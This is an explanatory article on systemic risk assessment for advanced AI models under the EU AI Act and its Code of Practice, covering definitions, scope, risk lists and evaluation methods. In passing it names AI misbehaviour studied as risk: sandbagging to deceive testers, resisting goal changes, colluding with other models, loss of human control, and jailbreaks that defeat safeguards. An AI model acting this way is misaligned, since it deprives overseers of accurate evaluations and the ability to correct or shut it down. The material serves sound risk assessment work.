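# Systemic risk assessment for general-purpose AI models

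## What systemic risk means and which models must be assessed for it

In European Union law, systemic risk assessment is the work a company must do to find out whether one of its most capable AI models could cause large-scale harm, and to decide whether the risk is small enough to accept. The duty comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Its fifth chapter concerns the underlying large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which one company trains and many others build into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models.

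The Act contains little detail on how to carry out an assessment. Most of the method is in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter describes the assessment step by step. A signatory is a provider that signs the Code and relies on it to show compliance.

### The definition, clause by clause

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the relevant terms. A general-purpose AI model (point 63) "displays significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. High-impact capabilities (point 64) match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk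 (point 65) is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

That is a dense sentence, and each part of it affects what a company has to look for.

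Point 2 separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore matter as much as a frequent smaller harm, and a complete assessment needs to cover how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be.

The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" tie systemic risk to what the leading models can do. On a strict reading, spam that less capable models could also write is not a systemic risk, however many people receive it. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve.

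Either reach or harmful effects can satisfy the definition's requirement of market impact. Because the definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a provider cannot wait for the harm to happen before treating the risk as real.

The value chain is everyone involved in making and using a model: suppliers, the model's provider, companies that modify it, companies that build systems on it, organisations that deploy those systems, and users. A flaw in one model can appear in every product that contains the model. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market, for money or for free. A downstream provider builds the model into its own AI system. A downstream modifier changes someone else's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier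 takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risk. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, and they help courts interpret the law but do not impose duties. The examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. They also include lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its life. It also depends on factors such as the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the company releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

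The recital is slightly at odds with the definition. Models far behind the leading ones can produce discriminatory text and false news, so these risks are not obviously "specific to" advanced capabilities. A provider can cite the definition to leave them out, although a critic can cite the recital in response. The Code instead sets out five broad types of risk to consider and four specified risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

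Under the AI Act, whether a risk is systemic depends more on the source and scale of the danger than on whether it spreads from one institution to another, as it does in finance. Systemic risk among banks is the danger that one failure brings down others: a bank defaults, its lenders take losses and sell assets, prices fall, and banks that never dealt with the first one get into trouble. Under the Act, a model that gave many would-be attackers the know-how for a chemical weapon would pose a systemic risk even if no other model or company failed. The Act comes closest to the financial meaning at the end of recital 110, which describes a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

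### Which models the duty covers

*Article 51* (European Commission edition) classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 ×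 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while the same model trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it.

This test is attractive because a company can work out the result before the model exists. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, can therefore require the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider can include arguments that the model still poses no systemic risk. These arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Obligations on GPAI providers*, notes that the Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

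Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two will change over time. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, so a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations may match one that was above it two years earlier. An old model also stays above the threshold long after newer ones have overtaken it. Article 51 empowers the Commission to change the threshold for such reasons, but it was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026.

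The European Commission can designate models that the presumption misses, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists reach, scalability and scaffolding as reasons why a model below the threshold might still pose systemic risks. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools or work through long tasks. The Commission adds in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence.

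In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends largely on what a system is for, but not the duties for systemic-risk models. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 51 to 55 and the three definitions above unchanged.

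### What "general-purpose" may leave out

Both ways of classifying a model as having systemic risk require it to be a general-purpose model. A specialised model could therefore be dangerous in its own field and never be considered for the classification. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case.

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies some information about a protein (its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape or biological role) and the model predicts the rest, which makes it possible to design new proteins. The models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, while the larger two are available through an online service with safety filters.

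Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3's functions with a seven-step chain from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent, and judge that the model could make four of the steps easier. This is the weaker half of their case because they worked from the model's documentation, took no measurements, and call their ratings subjective. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and colleagues argue that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

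The legal half is stronger. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. ESM3 has that many parameters. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a narrower indicative test of more than 10^23 operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission, as supervisor, reads it. Excluding a protein model is odd, because the designation criteria mention biological sequences as a type of model input and output, and recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development as a concern.

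Qureshi and colleagues' compute figure for the smallest ESM3 needs correcting. They report 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens, but the rule of thumb above gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size, roughly 165 times less. Their figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails the guidelines' compute test as well as the language test, and dropping the language requirement alone would not bring it within the guidelines' scope.

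The paper proposes four remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it. The Commission could also revise its guidelines without anyone else's consent, and Qureshi and colleagues want it to do both. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose would be more robust but slow. Export controls on biological models might limit their spread abroad, but not misuse inside the EU. Without a change of this kind, the systemic-risk rules apply in practice mostly to large language models and their close relatives.

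### The duties, the Code and the dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some paperwork to do. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties under *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
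- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for general-purpose models generally, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those with systemic risk.

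Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign. Not signing is legal, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. Ahead of August 2026, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers had signed.

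Signing the Code commits a company to a method, but does not show that the company has followed it or that its models are safe. Signing also does not create a presumption of conformity, under which a regulator starts by assuming that a company complies. Article 55 reserves that presumption for compliance with harmonised European standards, and lets providers rely on the Code only until such a standard is published. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the legal duties and to publish the result, but this assessment covers the text of a code, not the conduct of its signatories.

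The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with powers that include requesting information and imposing fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models may still lawfully lack a full assessment.

### The assessment as a sequence

Under the Code, a provider first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose and describes how each might come about. It then analyses them, partly through model evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or brings about), and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Next it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Before release it records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, following the method in its Framework,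 the company's standing document on systemic risk. After release it monitors the model, and repeats the assessment if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold or the model's use changes substantially.

Under the Code, a provider decides whether risks are "acceptable" using its own criteria, which it must write down and justify, with a margin for error and change. Because the provider counts its safeguards when it decides, the risk it accepts is what risk managers in other fields call residual risk, meaning the risk left once safeguards are in place. The Code does not use that term.

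## How providers identify the risks a model poses

Identifying systemic risks is the first step of the assessment, and under the Code a provider analyses only the risks it has identified. A risk it leaves out at this step gets no further analysis unless later monitoring leads the provider to add it.

Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as independent experts, divides risk identification into two parts. First, the provider compiles its own list of candidate risks, examines each one and keeps those it finds to be systemic. Second, it adds the four specified systemic risks, whatever the first part produced. The criteria for both parts are in Appendix 1 of the Safety and Security chapter, available on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

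### Compiling the list

The provider starts from five overlapping types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the interests that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk protects. Headings this broad could cover almost anything, so the appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. They include major accidents and risks to:

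- critical sectors and infrastructure
- public mental health
- freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, and privacy
- the environment and non-human welfare
- economic security and democratic processes

The appendix also lists concentration of power and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content. The content category includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.

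The words "will draw upon" mean that a provider must consider these examples. It would still have followed the measure if it considered democratic processes, for instance, and concluded in good faith that its model posed no systemic risk of that kind.

The Code also requires the provider to use general information, which might come from the scientific literature, incident databases, studies of rival products or forecasts. The provider must combine this with what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents, near misses and the results of monitoring after release. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, or other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office can therefore influence the list of risks without rewriting the Code. For example, if it published a warning about chatbots and teenagers'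 mental health, every signatory would have to consider it in its next assessment.

Missing data is a weak reason to leave out a candidate risk. Under one of the chapter's recitals, the precautionary principle applies to risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and providers should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when identifying risks. A provider should therefore consider how people are likely to use the model in a year as well as how they use it now.

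### The filter

The provider then examines the nature and possible sources of each candidate risk. As in the Act's definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The last of these will rarely exclude anything, since other companies can build a general-purpose model into many products. The market requirement is less clear. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a narrow reading, on which only economic effects count. They favour a broad reading, on which serious damage to fundamental rights also counts because those rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. The definition supports them, since it refers to market impact "due to" effects on fundamental rights, although they concede that this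 wording does not settle the matter.

Six further characteristics can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic:

- it grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than safeguards can respond
- it can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse
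- a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm

The Code does not specify how many of these characteristics a risk needs or how much each one counts, so two careful providers could agree on which ones a risk has and still disagree about whether to keep it.

The appendix also gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as finding ways into computer systems, persuading people, planning far ahead or automating AI research. Ten are propensities, or things the model tends to do, such as discriminating, making up facts, resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models. The other thirteen are affordances and features of the model's surroundings, including its access to tools, the number of its users, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

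Looking for the sources of a risk helps a provider connect a broad social harm to something it can examine about its own model. For example, "harm to democracy" is hard to investigate directly, but a provider can test how persuasive its model is and count how many people use it.

### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" requires

Most of the difficulty comes from the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues identify three ways to read this requirement.

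If "risk" means a category of harm, such as cyberattacks or discrimination, hardly any risk is specific to the leading models, because older models can contribute to the same harms. This reading would exclude even some of the four risks that the Code makes mandatory.

On a second reading, a risk qualifies if its level, meaning how likely and how severe the harm is, is significantly higher with the leading models than with less capable ones. For instance, an older chatbot might repeat textbook facts about a pathogen, while a leading model might help a novice through the difficult steps of producing it. Both contribute to the risk of biological attack, but the leading model adds much more.

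The broadest reading requires only that the leading models have the relevant capability, even if many other models have it too. The ability to write fluent text would be enough, so almost any large-scale harm from a language model could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the second, narrower one prevails. The Code mostly lists advanced capabilities, and they read the Commission's July 2025 guidelines as excluding ordinary text or image generation. Article 51 also supports the narrower reading, since using benchmarks and training compute to identify high-impact capabilities would make little sense if every language model had them. So does Recital 110, which describes systemic risk as increasing with capability.

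A risk can therefore be large without being systemic. Fake intimate images, which the Code names, are an example. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the frontier already produce them. A provider could argue that its more advanced model adds little to the danger. But a model built into a social media platform can make such images much easier to create and spread, as happened with the Grok chatbot on X. The added risk comes from the model's reach and surroundings, though, so it is debatable whether it is "specific to" the model's capabilities.

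The second reading also needs a baseline, which the Code does not supply. Nearly every new model increases some risks compared with a model from three years ago, but the same model may increase none compared with a rival released last month. A provider that wants a short list of risks has an incentive to choose the more recent baseline.

### Two candidates worked through

Suppose millions of people use a provider's model as a chatbot, and other companies build it into companion apps. Some users come to depend on it emotionally. Should the provider treat this as a systemic risk?

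The candidate risk belongs on the initial list because the Code names public mental health. The appendix also lists several plausible sources of the risk: the model's ability to persuade or manipulate, its number of users, and its use for unsuitable purposes, such as replacing a therapist. If a significant share of users suffered harm, the effect on public health could satisfy the market requirement. Companion apps would spread the problem along the value chain because they inherit much of the model's conversational style.

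On the second reading, whether the risk is specific depends on whether more capable models make dependence more common or more severe. A provider could say that the risk is old, since people became attached to much simpler chatbots long before today's models existed. But more capable models may well increase it, because a model that remembers past conversations and replies in a natural voice seems easier to bond with. To find out, the provider could follow comparable groups of users on an older and a newer model and measure how much time they spend with it, how they react to losing access and whether they withdraw from other people. Until there is good evidence, the provider has to make a judgement. The precautionary recital favours keeping the risk on the list, at least for a consumer chatbot with a very large audience. The case would be much weaker for a model that businesses use mainly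 to write software.

Suppose recruiters use a model, through other companies' products, to rank job applicants, and it gives lower scores to equally qualified people from some ethnic groups. This potential risk is also easy to classify, because the Code lists non-discrimination among its examples and discriminatory bias among its sources of risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that it meets the market requirement even on a narrow economic reading, because biased hiring prevents employers from finding the best workers. The bias can also spread widely if many recruitment products use the same model, so an applicant rejected by one employer may face it again at the next.

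Hacker and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether the risk of discrimination is specific to advanced models. Larger models trained with human or AI feedback can show less explicit bias, such as openly stereotyped statements. Implicit bias, which shows up in associations and decisions, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Another large comparison found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models are not necessarily fairer. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models for more tasks and trust them more.

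This last argument is weaker than it looks, because wide use is a matter of reach, which the definition treats separately from capability. A provider could accept all the claims about wide use and still deny that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. The best answer is that reach and capability are connected in practice, because employers hand over more decisions to a more capable model, and each of those decisions is an opportunity for bias. That seems a reasonable basis for keeping discrimination on the list, but the text does not require a provider to accept it.

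The six contributing characteristics do not resolve either case, although they show where the two differ.

| Contributing characteristic | Emotional dependence on chatbots | Discrimination in hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with capability | Plausible, but needs measuring | Mixed evidence |
| Grows with reach | Yes | Yes |
| Materialises quickly | Usually not, since attachment takes time to form | Yes, from the first applicants onwards |
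| Triggers other risks | Possibly, if dependent users are easier to manipulate | Possibly, since losing work affects housing and credit |
| Hard to reverse | For some users | For rejected applicants, even if the provider corrects the model |
| Few actors, large effect | Yes, if one company's design choice affects millions | Yes, if many tools rely on one model |

On these judgements, discrimination looks like the slightly stronger case, but a provider that weighted the rows differently could reverse the ranking.

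The specificity requirement can also produce strange results. Hacker and colleagues cite a study of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, that found error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Those models are now old, and if better models make fewer errors, false information becomes less "specific" to the most advanced models as the technology improves. To keep it on the list, a provider would have to argue that the remaining errors do more harm because they are more convincing. Hacker and colleagues think environmental damage does meet the requirement, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. One could object that a model's electricity use comes from its size and the computation it performs, not from its capabilities.

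### What wider searches find

Researchers have compiled much longer lists of AI risks, which a provider can use to check its own. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) focuses on large-scale harms. It identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks, drawn from 86 documents. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 documents from three academic databases, then read 112 more closely to select the 86.

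The Code requires providers to consider nearly all of the taxonomy's 13 categories, but to carry only about a third of them through to full analysis. Four categories correspond roughly to the specified systemic risks: control, warfare (which includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons), security (which includes cyber warfare) and information (which overlaps with manipulation). The other nine are democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, irreversible change and power. Seven of these nine appear in some form among the Code's five types or its examples. The exceptions are failures of governance, which a company is poorly placed to assess on its regulator's behalf, and irreversible social change, although the Code treats irreversibility as a contributing characteristic.

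The two lists of risk sources differ more. Alongside technical properties, Uuk and colleagues include races between developers, winner-take-all markets, dependence on a few suppliers and confusion over who is responsible for harm. The Code mostly lists properties of a model or of the setting in which people use it. A provider working only from the Code's appendix might overlook how its own commercial pressures affect safety.

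The MIT AI Risk Repository covers a wider range of risks. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected existing lists of risks and classified their contents. They screened 7,945 of the 17,288 articles their search returned, using machine-learning software to judge when further reading was unlikely to find anything relevant. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents, including some that experts recommended. It classifies the entries by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. It also sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which cover topics such as privacy, inequality, environmental harm and overreliance on AI (including emotional dependence).

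The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues examined covered on average only eight of the 24 subdomains. Just 7% included risks from interactions between AI systems. These risks could matter more as companies deploy AI agents that deal with one another. The Code lists such interactions as sources of risk, but not as a risk in their own right.

The third catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024), has a more practical purpose. It briefly describes risk sources and measures against them. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab, which writes material for technical standards, put it in the public domain so that people writing standards and codes could copy from it directly. They ordered it broadly by the stages of a model's life, from training data and evaluation to deployment and social impact, and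 designed it partly as a checklist for identifying risks.

Some of the catalogue's entries describe dangers that one provider would struggle to find by examining one model. For instance, if many financial firms use similar models, the models may react to the same market signal in the same way and cause a sudden crash, even though each could behave sensibly on its own. The catalogue also treats weaknesses in safety measures, such as misleading benchmarks, as sources of risk alongside dangerous capabilities.

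The three catalogues help providers avoid overlooking risks, but they don't show which risks matter most and give little help in deciding which to keep. Uuk and colleagues describe what academics have written without judging whether it is plausible, and many of their 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. They also took search terms and definitions from the AI Act, which accounts for some of the agreement between their categories and the Code. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks in the same way. These two reviews are also not fully independent, because Uuk and Slattery worked on both. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their catalogue is incomplete and leave users to rank the risks.

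### The dispute over the four specified risks

The Code settles that question in advance for four risks. Its definitions are broad:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents. They include making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, and making the weapons much more harmful.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
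- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list, alongside cyber offence, weapons risks, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the present four risks remained on that list. Discrimination had moved to a separate list of other risks for providers to consider, together with privacy, democratic processes and further risks to rights and society. The final text of July 2025 kept discrimination off the mandatory list but strengthened the treatment of the other risks by requiring every signatory to work through the five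 types and draw on the examples.

Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the negotiations over which risks to cover. One side wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society, while the other wanted equal concern for harms such as discrimination, which may be more likely to occur now and to affect vulnerable people. A wider scope would have created more uncertainty for providers and made their costs harder to calculate.

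The main legal argument for a short list is that the Act is narrow. The drafting chairs and vice-chairs made a related point in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, since the Act's definition of systemic risk concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to such risks. They did not defend the choice of these four risks in particular, but their reading of the law helps explain why the four were kept. In each case, a more capable model could plausibly give an attacker much more help or become much harder to control.

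Recital 110 complicates this argument. The Code says that its four risks take account of the "international approaches" mentioned in the recital. Yet the sentence of the recital that lists weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models also lists harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The recital does not require the Code to make all of these mandatory, but it cannot explain why the drafters chose some and left out others. That explanation has to come from the specificity requirement, which does not clearly exclude discrimination, as the hiring example shows.

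A short list is also more practical, because thorough testing needs specialists, time and computing power, and a company that had to test every social harm to the same standard might test all of them badly. This is a good reason to set priorities, but it does less to justify the ones chosen, because discrimination is easier to measure than some of the risks on the list. A tester can give a model the same CV under two names and compare the scores. There is no equally direct test of whether people will lose control of a future model.

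Supporters of a narrow scope can also point to two other sets of EU rules, though neither requires the provider of an underlying model to look for a bias that many products might inherit from it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, explicitly including discrimination. It does not cover a model that nobody has built into a very large platform or search engine. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, but these apply mainly to the companies that build and use the finished system, and the 2026 amendments postponed them.

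Hacker and colleagues criticize the short list most directly, arguing that the Code sidelines fundamental rights, which appear among the four specified risks only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation. They acknowledge that the general identification process can still cover rights, but doubt whether providers and the AI Office will use it that way in practice.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory that skipped discrimination altogether would break its commitment, and the chapter's recitals require it to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where there is doubt. But a provider must fully analyse cyber offence even if it believes the risk is small, whereas it can stop analysing discrimination as soon as it decides that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It also has a financial incentive to decide this, because keeping the risk means paying for more analysis and testing, and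 possibly for safeguards. When the evidence is as mixed as it is for hiring tools, that incentive could easily determine whether the provider keeps the risk.

Hacker and colleagues propose changing the Act so that its definition of systemic risk no longer depends on the most advanced models or on market impact. Lawmakers could still limit the heaviest duties to a few models, for example by training compute or company size, but they would present this as a practical choice about whom to regulate. The proposal would remove most of the problems with the filter, but it would need new legislation, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change the definition.

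A revision of the Code would be quicker. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. The drafters could then add large-scale discrimination back to the specified risks, although they would still have to show that it meets the Act's definition. Meanwhile, the AI Office could publish guidance on what counts as a fair comparison between advanced and less advanced models, and ask providers to justify rejecting candidate risks.

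## Testing models for weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires providers to run model evaluations to find out how much their model contributes to each systemic risk they have identified. These evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of the field, beyond ordinary best practice. They must also include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model freely, because a fixed list of questions can only reveal problems its writers thought of.

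Weapons risks, cyber offence and loss of control depend largely on what a model can do and how it acts, so technical tests can reveal a good deal about them. Harmful manipulation, the remaining specified risk, also depends on how people respond, so assessing it requires experiments on persuasion.

### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full assessment that a provider must complete before release. Between full assessments the provider also runs lighter checks, such as automated tests at set points in training, which need not meet this standard.

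Under the appendix, a rigorous evaluation has internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues suggests ways to show this, including large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of what the model did, and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider can support it by documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. Reproducibility means other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. For example, a provider that runs a virology exam a thousand times may get accurate and reproducible results, yet learn little about laboratory work.

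Models often fail a task because the tester prompted them poorly, allowed too little computing time or withheld a useful tool. Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that the test captures the model's full abilities. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people misusing the model in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the tools and surrounding software that people will probably use with the model. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, a single attempt with a plain prompt is not enough. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

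The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. A model that solves a task one time in five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of solving it at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practice with Appendix 3.2. Its examples include results over five attempts in weapons tests and flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

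Appendix 3.3 covers the provider's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The more a provider's decision to accept a risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. This testing includes attempts to defeat the safeguard by jailbreaking (using prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or fine-tuning. The provider also needs to know what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, so the evaluation team should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

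Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work can indicate this expertise. Teams also need information about the model, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix software faults that make the model look weaker than it is. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but this is not a fixed minimum. It also normally requires independent outside evaluators, who must receive adequate resources too.

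### What each method can show

Question sets are the cheapest method. Testers put hundreds or thousands of questions to a model and score the answers automatically, which makes the results easy to repeat and compare. The scores show what a model knows and how well it reasons about written problems. A low score is some reassurance if the testers did a good job of eliciting the model's abilities, but a high score shows only that an attacker would have one fewer obstacle.

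Task-based tests require the model to do something. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). In many cyber tests, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag", so testers can easily check whether it succeeded. Narrow tasks measure skills one at a time, but a real attack combines many.

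Red-teaming is one form of the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. If testers get a model to cause harm even once, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, they may only have run out of time or ideas. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. A safeguard that withstood human testers a year earlier may therefore need retesting.

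Human uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, ideally assigned at random. These studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help a malicious person make a weapon, but they are slow and expensive, and participants have to work on a safer substitute for the real task.

A model can act over many steps in a simulated environment, such as an imitation of a company's computer network. This shows whether it can combine its separate skills into a complete attack, and what it does when nobody directs each step. The realism of the result depends on what the builders include in the environment.

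The Code also lists two more specialised methods. Model organisms are models that researchers give an undesirable trait in order to study it. Proxy evaluations replace classified material, for instance on nuclear weapons, with a related task that testers can use safely.

### Biology: a laboratory trial with novices

Leading language models outperform experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory.

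A trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 also used the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that filter dangerous content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each participant belonged to.

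The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning (assembling and copying pieces of DNA) and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

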